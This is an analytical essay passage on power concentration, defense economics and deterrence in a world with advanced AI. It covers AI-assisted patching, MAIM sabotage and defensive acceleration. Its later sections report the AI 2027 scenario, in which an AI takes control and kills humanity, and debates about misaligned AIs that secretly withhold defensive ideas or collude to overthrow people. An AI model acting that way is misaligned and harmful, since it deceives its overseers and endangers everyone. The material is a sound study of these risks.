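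With weakest-link goods, a holder gains nothing by contributing less than the others, because it would lower its own protection too. If the holders are identical, each is willing to supply 2.3 units as long as it expects the rest to do so. That is also the best level for the group, since all 70 have to contribute more for protection to increase. They may fall short of it because they don't trust one another, or because one of them is poor. A holder for whom the system is worth only 2 will supply about 0.7 units, which leaves everyone with a 50 percent chance of being protected. Varian concludes that when costs differ, adding members makes weakest-link systems less reliable, since a larger group is more likely to include a very weak member.

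In Varian's two-party model of weakest-link goods, the parties solve the problem of trust by acting openly, one after the other. The second party matches the first, so the first has no reason to hold back. When security depends on the parties' combined effort, taking turns never helps and can reduce security, because the first party can refuse to contribute and leave the job to the second, as Hore-Belisha hoped Britain could do to France.

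Some experimental evidence supports this distinction. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people contribute in sequence and found, as theory predicts, the least free riding for weakest-link goods and the most for best-shot goods.

### Shared code, disease warnings and early access

According to OpenAI, open-source software makes up an estimated 70 to 90 percent of modern software, and small teams with little time or money maintain many critical projects. Fixing this code is close to a best-shot good, because one good patch can serve every user. The same is true of popular closed software. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI's engineers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two serious flaws in Chrome, which Google then patched. Everyone who installed the update benefited from a search they had not paid for. But each holder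 still has to install the patch, and installation is more like a weakest-link good among closely connected holders.

Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (June 2026) describes the first week of the security company's joint project with OpenAI. Dozens of engineers used AI to search 19 open-source projects, including Python and the file-transfer tool cURL. They found hundreds of bugs and proposed 64 sets of changes, 37 of which the projects had already accepted. In one case, the AI set up an automated testing system in under a day, a job the company estimates would have taken an expert two to three weeks.

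Trail of Bits says finding bugs is now the easy part, and most of the work is confirming that a bug is real, judging how serious it is and writing a fix that maintainers will accept. This is the company's account of its own project, but it fits the experience of the Linux developers. A small holder may therefore help more by sending a maintainer a tested patch, or by paying someone to sort existing reports, than by sending another AI-generated report.

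Disease surveillance combines both rules. Once one laboratory has identified a new disease and published its genome, others can start work on tests and vaccines, so identification is a best-shot good. But somebody has to notice the first cases, which may appear where the clinics are worst. If cases double every four days, a 20-day delay in noticing the outbreak means 32 times as many cases at the start of the response. A rich holder with good laboratories therefore has a selfish reason to pay for clinics elsewhere, and it can do so without promising to defend anyone.

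Some AI companies now give selected defenders early or special access to their most capable models. Anthropic distributed Claude Mythos Preview to a chosen group through Project Glasswing. Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet* compares Glasswing with OpenAI's Daybreak program, which had about 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces by September 2026. OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidized access, training and support, starting in the United States (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). The program helps with both best-shot and weakest-link goods, since OpenAI plans to give priority to groups such as open-source maintainers, whose fixes can protect everyone, and water utilities, which often lack the staff and money to protect themselves.

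These defenders don't have to form a coalition, but they depend on the provider. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that applying guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Users of Claude Fable 5 have already seen how suddenly a provider or government can withdraw access. A hegemon that ran such a program could exclude the holders it meant to attack.

OpenAI argues, "No single company can secure the systems we all depend on." It was among the more than 150 organizations that signed an open letter in August 2026 calling for coordinated action. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that the signatories want more defenders to have capable models and want governments to fund cyber defense. Many signatories sell security products and so stand to gain, but even a holder with a frontier model runs code that others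 maintain.

### Help without an alliance

Holders can cooperate without forming a standing coalition. A person who publishes a patch promises nothing further, and a holder who installs it takes on no duty to fight for anyone. Even a permanent organization can require fairly little of its members. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center gives thousands of American public bodies threat warnings and help with incidents, without requiring them to fight for one another.

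Standards suit weakest-link goods. A court should set a required level of care and charge only those who fall below it because, as Varian shows, making whoever fails pay for all the damage is not enough in this case. With a standard, each holder also knows what to expect from the others. Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag favor combining regulation with insurance in many private settings in *Interdependent Security* (2002). For example, an insurer could charge more to a firm that doesn't install updates. Both approaches need courts or regulators that the hegemon doesn't control.

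Markets can also spread the cost of a search. A security company could spend ten units finding every flaw in the example and sell the fixes to ten customers for slightly more than one unit each. Murphy and Stone observe that some of large technology companies' security spending already benefits people who use Apple's devices or run services on Google's infrastructure. But many of those customers also run their own programs, which outsiders are unlikely to fix unless the customers pay them.

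States that can't build frontier models could combine these forms. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such states negotiate guaranteed access to models with the states that produce them, and pool AI capability with others in their region. Pooling comes closer to a coalition because the members must decide who pays, where to put the computers and who gets to use them first in a crisis.

Lighter cooperation works best for things that people can copy. A patch or a disease warning is just as useful to its author after others have received it. But a city that fires an interceptor missile to protect its neighbor has one fewer for itself, and a repair crew can't work in two towns at once. A holder that expects allies to send interceptors or crews needs them to commit before the attack, and needs a reason to believe they will keep that commitment even if it leaves them exposed.

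## Where attack has the advantage, is a coalition the only protection?

A holder that can neither block an attack nor count on allies may still be safe if the hegemon would lose too much by attacking. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, George Orwell thought that whether a weapon gives weak people this kind of power depends mainly on how hard it is to make. Almost any country could get rifles, so Boers, Bulgarians and Moroccans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Tanks, battleships and bombers required heavy industry, so they made strong states stronger. He wrote that a simple weapon "gives claws to the weak", but only while nobody can counter it.

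AI has features of both kinds of weapon. Training a frontier model takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, but anyone can copy an open-weight model, and a typical successful run in AISI's December test cost $168, which a household could afford. However, the hegemon may be able to use a better model to find and close the same attack routes first, and then the weak holder's weapon no longer works.

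Orwell expected the atomic bomb, like the battleship, to be a weapon that few countries could build. He thought three or four would be able to, and that they would tacitly agree not to use it on one another while threatening people who could not retaliate. Nine countries, including North Korea, now have nuclear weapons, more than he expected, but firms, cities and households still cannot build them.

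### Retaliation by a single holder

A weaker state with nuclear weapons doesn't have to win a war. It only needs some of its weapons to survive a first strike, so that it can do terrible damage in return. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a formula. Let V be what the attacker gains if its first strike destroys every weapon that could hit back, and π the chance that it does. Let D be the damage the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I the cost of the attack itself. Attacking pays only if

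πV − (1 − π)D − I > 0, which is the same as V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π.

This condition does not include the ratio of the two sides' resources. A hegemon thirty times as strong as its target faces the same threshold as an attacker of equal strength, unless its extra strength raises π.

Suppose a state keeps four missile submarines at sea, and any one of them could do 1,000 units of damage to the hegemon. The hegemon loses 1 unit from the attack itself, and its chance of destroying each submarine is independent of the others.

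| Chance of destroying each submarine | Chance of destroying all four | Gain needed to justify an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6% | about 15,000 |
| 90% | 66% | about 526 |
| 99% | 96% | about 42 |

A hegemon that valued domination at 100 would attack only in the last case. But the chances of finding each submarine may not be independent, because a new sensor that finds one will probably find the others too. If the hegemon has a 90 percent chance of finding all four and otherwise finds none, the threshold falls from 526 to about 112.

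Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that AI could weaken a state's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack by making the ocean "transparent" and locating mobile missile launchers on land. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that autonomous weapons might disable a state's command centers before it could order a counterattack. It also points out that nuclear powers would have to plan for these threats as soon as they became plausible, which could make a crisis more dangerous even if the technology did not work.

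States may struggle to adapt to new attacks in time. Construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) uses this example to argue that, if AI speeds up science significantly, an adversary could find new ways to defeat such systems faster than their owners could modify them.

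In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would have trouble disarming a nuclear power. The target can disconnect its command system from outside networks, which makes it hard to disable by cyberattack. The attacker might send tiny drones to jam missile launchers with small explosions, but it would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads ready to fire. An attacker that destroyed 95 percent of 500 warheads would still face 25. Both sides are predicting the effects of technology that doesn't exist yet, but Delaney's argument has an advantage because a disarming strike must work almost perfectly the first time.

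A state could also make retaliation automatic, as the Soviet Union tried to do with a system called Dead Hand. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the arguments for and against. Supporters say hypersonic missiles and other new weapons leave leaders too little time to respond, so automation would help guarantee a counterattack. Critics consider it highly dangerous. If an automatic system had a 1 percent chance each year of launching by mistake, it would have about a 26 percent chance of doing so within 30 years.

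*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, shows that retaliation can keep the peace however easy attack becomes. In its model of two equal states, a war can cost so much that a state would rather stay at peace than attack and be certain of winning. This happens when

c > v/2 + δ(μ + a).

In this condition, c is the cost of the war, v the value of the disputed issues, μ the value of the loser's territory, a the peacetime arms spending that the winner would save, and δ the weight states give to the future. With v at 0.4, δ at 0.9, μ at 0.5 and a at 0.1, a war has to cost more than 0.74 to rule out an attack. Since each state has resources of 1 per period and the winner keeps paying the cost forever, only a ruinous war would cost that much, though a nuclear war plausibly would.

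Retaliation is therefore an exception to the claim that holders must combine where attack is easy, but few holders can use it. A state without nuclear weapons can rely on an ally's, but that is a kind of coalition. If it tries to build its own, it may provoke the attack it fears. Bressler and colleagues mention Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear program. A firm or city would need some other threat, perhaps to stop making a part that the hegemon cannot get elsewhere.

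### Sabotaging a bid for dominance

States might also act before a rival becomes strong enough to attack them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI has to expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals would probably start with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centers, and threaten wider hostilities if those failed.

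The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which two nuclear powers each hold back because the other could retaliate. But MAIM works by stopping the project, so the saboteur doesn't need to be able to retaliate after losing, and its rival doesn't need to know who was responsible.

Hendrycks and colleagues think that something like this will happen by default. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no major power could trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully, and that each could sabotage a rival's project. Data centers are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most AI laboratories have lax security, and a few blockages could stop the supply of advanced chips for months or years. They propose making sabotage less chaotic through agreed steps of escalation, talks about what would provoke an attack, and inspections.

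*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares this with the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise advise states not to protect their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that a threat of sabotage would deter a state, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If sabotage works 80 percent of the time, a state that carries on still has a one-in-five chance of success, while a state that gives up has none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state that carries on, because it makes the most dangerous methods less attractive and forces the state to spend money on protection.

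Sabotage may also cause only a delay. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the American AI safety institute MIRI, points out that developers can restart training from a saved copy. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have damaged. In the tabletop exercises MIRI describes, sabotage slowed both the American and Chinese projects but never stopped either. MIRI concludes that rivals would probably have to threaten much more than a state's AI project to deter it if it hopes to rule the world, and that this could lead to war.

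Researchers also disagree about when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as a red line that triggers sabotage when crossed. MIRI thinks this may leave too little time to respond, and that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, where the attack itself is a clear line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, and that vague threats can work too. American generals, for example, have suggested that the United States might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how bad the attack would have to be.

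A state also has to know how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that this is harder than the proposal assumes. Inspections would help, but MIRI points out that the argument is circular, because states are supposed to get inspections by threatening sabotage, yet without inspections they may not know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja rightly say that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, but that doesn't make MAIM easier to operate.

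Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that this kind of deterrence would delay American AI development by at least six months. He multiplies the probabilities that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (70 percent), that it would then carry out effective sabotage (60 percent), and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). These are personal judgments, and raising each to 80 percent would raise the result to about 51 percent.

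Researchers at RAND suggest less aggressive approaches. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that it can deter conflict without stopping its own progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A state that thinks it could survive coming second has less reason to attack whoever is ahead.

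One strong state could carry out sabotage without a coalition, and any other holder that feared the target would benefit. Each capable state might therefore wait for another to take the risk, much as the European powers did in the 1930s. A town or small firm could do little but hope that somebody acted. A hegemon could also use sabotage to keep every other holder's AI weak.

### Catching and punishing the attacker

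As Lohn noted, one misstep can end an intruder's attack. Some security specialists call this the attacker's dilemma. If detection also leads to punishment, a holder can be safe even though most attacks on it would work.

Let q be the chance that others detect the attack and punish the attacker, L the attacker's loss if they do, and G its gain if they don't. Attacking doesn't pay if

qL > (1 − q)G, which is the same as q > G ÷ (G + L).

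With G at 10 and L at 40, q has to exceed 0.2, so a holder doesn't need to catch most attackers if the punishment is severe enough.

Larger attacks are often easier to detect. In this example, deterrence requires a 20 percent chance of exposure. If an intruder has a 5 percent chance of exposure at each computer it enters, breaking into one computer is worth the risk, but breaking into five is not, because the chance of exposure rises to about 23 percent. People can also reveal an attack. If 100 people know about a plan and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it, there is a 63 percent chance that somebody will. A hegemon that used AI to do the same work with ten people would reduce this to about 10 percent, which is too low for deterrence.

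The formula also assumes that an attacker loses its gains when others catch it. That may be true of stolen money, but a hegemon that has taken over a city can keep it even if everyone knows what happened. The expected punishment, qL, then has to exceed the gain, G, which requires q to be above 0.25 in the example. If L is smaller than G, even certain detection is not enough.

Police and courts can punish an ordinary criminal, but the other holders may have to punish a hegemon themselves. Suppose eight holders can each impose a loss of 5 by refusing to trade with the hegemon. Together they impose the loss of 40 and deter it if q is above 0.25. If only one of them acts, L is 5 and the hegemon still comes out ahead, because it gains 10. Each holder has a reason to leave the punishment to others, because a boycott reduces its own trade and may not help a victim that has already fallen.

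Punishment of this kind therefore still requires cooperation, but it is less demanding than a defensive alliance because the holders don't have to share secrets or send equipment to one another. They do have to agree on what counts as an attack, and the hegemon has to believe that enough of them will respond.

A superintelligent system might make all of this irrelevant by helping a hegemon move factories underground or into space, where nobody could watch them, and then attack with weapons the others had never seen. If the attack left none of the other holders able to respond, L would be zero and even certain detection could not deter it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state to build an obedient artificial general intelligence completely dominates the others and faces no credible threat of retaliation.

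This objection is strong if the hegemon has a very large lead. Delaney points out that the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides' AI, and that reaching superintelligence a week earlier would not automatically bring supremacy. If other holders' systems stay almost as capable, they may still be able to detect preparations for an attack and hurt the hegemon. Nuclear weapons could also preserve some threat of retaliation after the hegemon had pulled well ahead in everything else. A holder that has fallen far behind and has no nuclear weapons would have neither protection.

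### The case for a monopoly of force

*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* argues that spreading powerful AI widely is a mistake if it lets people make cheap weapons that nobody can stop. Threats of retaliation can restrain a few governments, but they work less well as the number of owners grows, since some owners may be irrational or willing to die. If each owner of a catastrophic weapon has a one-in-1,000 chance of using it in a given year, the yearly chance of disaster is 0.9 percent with nine owners and 63 percent with a thousand.

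The essay also argues that defenders probably couldn't keep up. An attacker could release two diseases at once with little extra effort, while defenders would need the capacity to handle both. Even if they solved that problem, one dangerous technology they had overlooked might still defeat them. The essay therefore argues for a monopoly by the United States and China, which would still let people use less dangerous kinds of AI.

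*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known statement of this worry. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Orwell had already imagined a bomb as easy to make as a bicycle or an alarm clock, and thought it might bring either barbarism or the end of the police state.

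Bostrom hypothesizes that continued invention will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Today, governments cannot reliably stop small groups from doing what nearly everyone opposes, states have no dependable way to solve global problems together, and people have many different motives. Possible remedies include policing thorough enough to prevent almost any forbidden act, and much stronger global governance. Bostrom does not claim the hypothesis is true, and he recognizes that the surveillance needed for such policing could help a tyrant.

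Whoever holds such a monopoly could become the hegemon, but *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that most people might still live well. AI could create so much wealth that a few generous rulers could support everyone at little cost. They could also protect this arrangement from the other rulers by threatening retaliation, as North Korea's nuclear weapons protect its government from the United States.

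A commenter on the essay replies that many people enjoy power over others, often more than they enjoy being generous. The commenter thinks ordinary people gained political rights largely because firearms let them threaten their rulers, so spreading cheap weapons would help protect them. North Korea's weapons protect its government, but its citizens have no similar way to threaten it.

The commenter also distinguishes harming a powerful state from defeating it. A small group might kill many people with a disease, but it could not conquer an army. This is a good reason to think that cheap weapons would not automatically make their owners rulers. But it doesn't rebut Bostrom's argument, because a group that only wanted to kill people would not need to conquer anyone.

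Both arguments could be right. If many holders could each destroy a city, a hegemon might hesitate to attack any of them, and one of them might eventually destroy a city anyway. The choice depends on whether catastrophic violence by a few holders is a greater danger than domination by the hegemon. But controlling a weapon doesn't require a single ruler. A group of states could jointly inspect laboratories and restrict dangerous materials, under rules that limit what any member can do. Such a coalition would also protect its members from the most reckless holders, not only the strongest.

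### When neither side has a clear advantage

A monopoly of force would also end the cost of preparing for war. Bressler and colleagues find that this saving can be large enough for states to do better, on average, when attack is very easy than when attack and defense are evenly matched. As the advantage shifts from defense toward attack, states have to spend more on weapons to keep the peace, until no amount they can afford is enough.

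Once war becomes unavoidable in the model, a further advantage for the attacker can make it less costly. Part of the reason is that extra weapons matter most when the two sides are evenly matched. The attacker's chance of winning is

mA ÷ (mA + D),

where A and D are the two sides' arms and m measures the advantage of attack, so it is the inverse of r. If both sides have equal arms and m is 1, an attacker that adds 10 percent more raises its chance from 50 to 52.4 percent. If m is 9, the same increase raises it from 90 to only 90.8 percent. States therefore have less reason to put everything they have into the war.

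Wars also end sooner when attack is easy. Bressler and colleagues assume that each military operation has an r ÷ (r + 1) chance of ending in stalemate, where a higher r means attack is harder, and that the war continues after a stalemate. A war therefore takes 1 + r operations on average, which is 11 when r is 10, 2 when r is 1, and 1.1 when r is 0.1. But states usually avoid war when r is high enough, so the worst outcomes occur at intermediate values of r, where deterrence is expensive and any war is long and destructive.

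Napoleon's campaigns illustrate the difference. In 1806 he invaded Prussia with the 160,000 men he had at hand and took Berlin 19 days later. Russia was much harder to attack because of its distances and poor farmland, so in 1812 he assembled 685,000 men and spent months gathering supplies, but he still lost most of that army. Japan's experience fits the argument for unification. More than a century of civil war ended there around 1600, after siege cannons and permanent armies made it possible to conquer the whole country, and a long peace followed.

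The gain in average welfare is little comfort to a weak holder, because in the model it comes from the winner of a war no longer needing weapons, while the loser gets nothing from then on. Two equal states have similar chances of winning, but a holder facing a hegemon thirty times as strong is much less likely to win. The worst cases also lie near r = 1, where the 70 holders in the earlier example could save themselves by combining. The two-state model leaves out that option.

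Bressler and colleagues think states would do better to unite by agreement, as Alexander Hamilton and John Jay urged the American states to do, than to try to conquer the world. Oceans and mountains still make some attacks difficult, nuclear weapons may make victory too destructive to be worthwhile, and a bad government would be harder to remove if it ruled everyone. Uniting by agreement would avoid both arms races and war, but it is often hard to arrange, because a state that gives up its army may have no way to make its partners keep their promises.

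## Can defenses be built in time, and whom would they protect?

Holders who find it hard to unite could instead try to make defense easier, so that each needs less help. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, calls this defensive acceleration. People would prioritize speeding up defensive technologies over offensive ones, and would choose defenses that don't give central authorities more power.

Buterin thinks decentralized and democratic governments do best where defense is easy. Where it is hard, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. His models are Switzerland and Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia whose people long lived outside state control. He contrasts both with the castles of feudal lords.

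He also explains what would go wrong if people adopted only part of the program. If people spread AI widely but neglected defense, somebody could pose as everyone's protector and then stay in power permanently. If a central authority ran the defenses, it could itself become the threat. And if people only tried to slow technology down, whoever cheated would get ahead.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, Buterin described four kinds of defense:

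- Physical defense protects against large objects, such as missiles. Buterin is wary of weapons, because a tool built for one war may end up in a very different one. He prefers technologies that help people survive disruption, such as satellite internet, home solar power and local food production.
- Biological defense includes air filters, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and vaccines that villages could make for themselves.
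- Cyber defense deals with attacks where any reasonable person would agree who the attacker is. One example is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets people show that they are real and unique without revealing who they are.
- Information defense deals with scams and misinformation, where people may disagree about who is attacking whom. Buterin's main example is X's community notes.

In his reply to the AI 2027 scenario, Vitalik Buterin says most defenses should "armor the sheep", protecting potential victims rather than hunting down attackers. Hunting every possible attacker would require constant surveillance, normally run by a hegemon. A powerful AI could also take over the surveillance system and use it to attack.

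### Can the second-strongest AI keep up?

In AI 2027, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, releases a dozen diseases in mid-2030 and sends drones to kill the survivors. Vitalik Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly the same, even though the scenario also includes cures for cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

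He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, faster detection of infections by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, so if each patient would otherwise infect 15 others, the average would fall to about 0.8 and the outbreak would shrink. The factors multiply only if nearly everyone has all three protections. But the defenses can be useful without saving everyone, because an AI that already has a strong position may not risk it on an attack that will probably fail in part.

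Buterin's argument depends on three conditions. First, local authorities must run physical security, and Consensus-1 must not control all of them. Second, Consensus-1 must be unable to hack everyone's defenses at once. Third, it must not control information so completely that nobody tries to prepare. He thinks the first condition may or may not hold, since governments might build their own systems with open-source technology or might all depend on one contractor.

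Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better than hunting when both are possible. But societies deal with murder by hunting down murderers, because giving everyone enough body armor is not feasible. He also points out that a country can survive hacking and still lose a war. France, for example, could protect its power grid perfectly and then fall to an army of robots from factories in the United States and China.

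The comparison with murder fits a lone criminal better than a hegemon. Police can catch murderers because the state is much stronger than any of them. But no single AI holder is stronger than the hegemon, so hunting it would take a coalition.

Kokotajlo also expects power to become concentrated before the attack. He imagines the leading AI companies buying, joining or crushing their competitors during 2028, which could leave no independent second-strongest AI to build the defenses. He fears that even a surviving rival would lose if it were six months behind, because the strongest AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier.

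Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could help people seize power, replies to Kokotajlo that six months may not matter much, because a takeover and the rollout of broad physical defenses would both take years. He sees this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI development into one project.

Davidson's point holds only if the attack has to wait for construction too. Suppose defenders start six months after the hegemon and need 24 months to install their equipment. They finish six months early if the hegemon needs 36 months to build its robot army, but six months late if it needs only 24. A hegemon that can win by hacking or persuasion may not have to build anything.

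The value of a lead also depends on how quickly both sides are growing. If they follow the same path of exponential growth, one behind the other, the leader's advantage is:

| Time to double | Advantage from a three-month lead | Advantage from a six-month lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

If robot production doubles every year, as Davidson's picture of slow construction might suggest, a modest defensive advantage makes up for a lead of three or six months. If it doubles every month, a six-month lead gives a larger advantage than the hegemon's thirtyfold one in the earlier example, and the difference between three and six months matters a great deal.

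Buterin told 80,000 Hours that even a small lead could widen if growth kept accelerating. If each side's strength is inversely proportional to the time it has left before a major breakthrough, a leader with 12 months left is 1.5 times as strong as a rival with 18. Eleven months later, the rival is still six months behind, but the leader is seven times as strong because it has one month left and the rival has seven.

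### If there isn't enough time

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that people may have only a few years to prepare, while much of his program could take decades. His first answer is legal liability. For example, if an AI hacked someone's equipment and used it to cause a catastrophe, the owner could be liable, which would give owners a strong reason to secure their equipment.

If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI hardware could contain a chip that stops it from running unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, all sign an approval each week. The approval would cover every device or none, so the signers could not exempt a favored company or state.

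Such a pause would give holders time to install defenses. But states would have to agree on the chips and the signers in advance, so if time were short, a program meant to help people protect themselves would depend on international coordination. The pause would not restrain a hegemon that had secretly built hardware without the chip. Kokotajlo also favors international regulation of advanced AI. He believes attack generally has the advantage over defense, but thinks regulation could work even so.

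Defenses can also arrive late for political reasons. Buterin complained to 80,000 Hours that governments had lost interest in many disease defenses after Covid-19, although these would require no coercion and cost perhaps $5 billion at most. Better AI could help design air filters faster, but someone would still have to buy and install them.

### When the AI obeys an ambitious owner

Much of the exchange about AI 2027 concerns misaligned AI, which secretly pursues its own goals. Kokotajlo expects such an AI to appear to support defensive projects while avoiding the ones that could stop it. Davidson suggests the company could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas and check whether the AI had left out any good ones. Kokotajlo doubts enough people would agree on what the omissions meant.

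An obedient AI would not hide good defenses from its owner. But a hegemon that supplied AI to other holders could keep the best defenses for itself, and its customers would find this just as hard to prove.

Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion Kokotajlo began, worries that several misaligned AI systems would join forces to overthrow humanity. Davidson asks why one of them wouldn't make a deal with people and expose the others. If each AI obeys its owner, the AIs wouldn't plot together on their own, but two owners could still agree to divide the world between them.

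Kokotajlo also expects that making AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months, so the companies with the safest AI would fall behind. This delay mostly disappears if everyone already knows how to make AI obey. His other objections still apply, because a human hegemon can also buy its rivals, build more robots and use a six-month lead. A government could start from a stronger position than a treacherous AI, since it already has an army and the power to make laws. Vitalik Buterin himself considers actors close to the military the main source of risk.

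A human hegemon may be easier to deter than an AI in one respect, because a ruler who orders an attack could die if it goes wrong, while an AI could keep copies of itself in many places.

### How a wall can help an enemy

Even if defenses arrive in time, they may move the danger elsewhere. Any two rivals have two offense-defense balances, one for each direction of attack. The product of the two r values is their compound balance, which shows whether attack or defense is cheaper when each side can choose between them.

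One 2026 essay illustrates this with three invented countries. Nationplace has mountains, so Countryland must spend 3 units on an attack for each unit that Nationplace spends on defense, and r is 3. Countryland is much more exposed, so Nationplace needs to spend only 1 unit on an attack for every 6 that Countryland spends on defense, and r in that direction is one sixth.

The compound balance is 3 × 1/6, or one half. A value below 1 means that attack takes fewer resources than defense for both countries. If Nationplace puts 1 unit into attack and 1 into defense, Countryland needs 3 units to attack successfully but 6 to defend itself. If Countryland puts 6 units into attack and 6 into defense, Nationplace needs 1 unit to attack and 2 to defend. Countryland may therefore prefer to strike first, even though Nationplace is hard to invade.

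Countryland then builds a huge wall, which raises r against an attack by Nationplace from one sixth to 1. The compound balance rises to 3, and defense becomes cheaper for both countries.

But the third country, Stateground, has a contagious biological weapon. It had not used the weapon on Countryland because the disease could spread back, and Stateground could not afford to protect its own people. Countryland's wall now helps keep the disease inside Countryland, so Stateground can attack at much lower cost. Although the wall made Countryland safer from its other neighbor, it left Countryland much more vulnerable to Stateground. In the example, the compound balance between these two countries is 1/50.

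We could estimate the whole system's balance by taking the geometric mean of the two compound balances, which is the square root of 3 × 1/50, or about one quarter. Attack therefore has the advantage overall. The essay leaves open whether this is the best way to combine the two balances. Any average could mislead a holder, because a holder safe from nine rivals can still fall to the tenth.

Countryland could instead have invested in protection against disease, or let enough people cross the border that Stateground would still fear infection. It could also have allied with Stateground, but then a wall meant to let Countryland protect itself would have given it a new reason to need an ally.

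### The protected hegemon

If everyone can use a defensive technology, so can the hegemon. In the earlier example of a hegemon with 30 units and 70 holders with 1 unit each, a lone holder needs r above 30 to be safe from the hegemon, but the hegemon is safe from all 70 holders combined once r exceeds 70/30, or about 2.3.

| r | One holder defends itself alone | All 70 defend together | All 70 attack the hegemon |
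| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| 1 | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| 3 | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| 31 | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

As defense improves, the hegemon therefore becomes impossible to remove by force long before an ordinary holder can protect itself alone.

Defenses that come too late can also make conquests permanent. Suppose the hegemon captures 20 holders and all their resources while r is 1, so it has 50 units and the remaining holders have 50 in total. New technology then raises r to 3. The remaining holders can now protect themselves with a coalition of 17, but they would need more than 150 units to free the 20 captured holders.

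Outsiders would also be unable to rescue the hegemon's own population, which might be unable to free itself. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that Russian authorities let a protest take place, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and arrest them days or months later. To the government, this technology is a defense. Rulers have also needed soldiers and police willing to act against a crowd, and obedient robots would remove that limit on their power.

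Weaker defenses would not clearly be better for these people. At r = 1, the 70 holders could overthrow the hegemon and rescue its population if they all attacked together, but the hegemon could conquer any holder that stood alone.

The hegemon might be able to control a town without attacking it, by buying the land around it, hiring away its engineers, or refusing to sell it computer chips and medicine until it obeyed. A high r against armed attack wouldn't protect the town from these tactics.

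Greater wealth can also give the hegemon more military power later. Suppose its resources grow by 20 percent a year and everyone else's by 5 percent. If r is 40, each holder is safe at first, because the hegemon is only 30 times as strong. In the third year that ratio passes 40, and no holder is safe alone. After 20 years, the hegemon would have about 86 percent of all resources, even if it conquered no one.

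The resilience technologies that Buterin described to 80,000 Hours would help with part of this problem. A village with its own solar panels and food supply is harder to pressure by cutting off deliveries. However, one of his examples is Starlink, the satellite internet service. It makes a village less dependent on local cables but more dependent on SpaceX, which runs the satellites and can end the service.

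### Which defenses favor the weak

A defensive technology is most useful to dispersed holders if it is cheap, usable without anyone's permission, and hard for the hegemon to turn into a means of attack.

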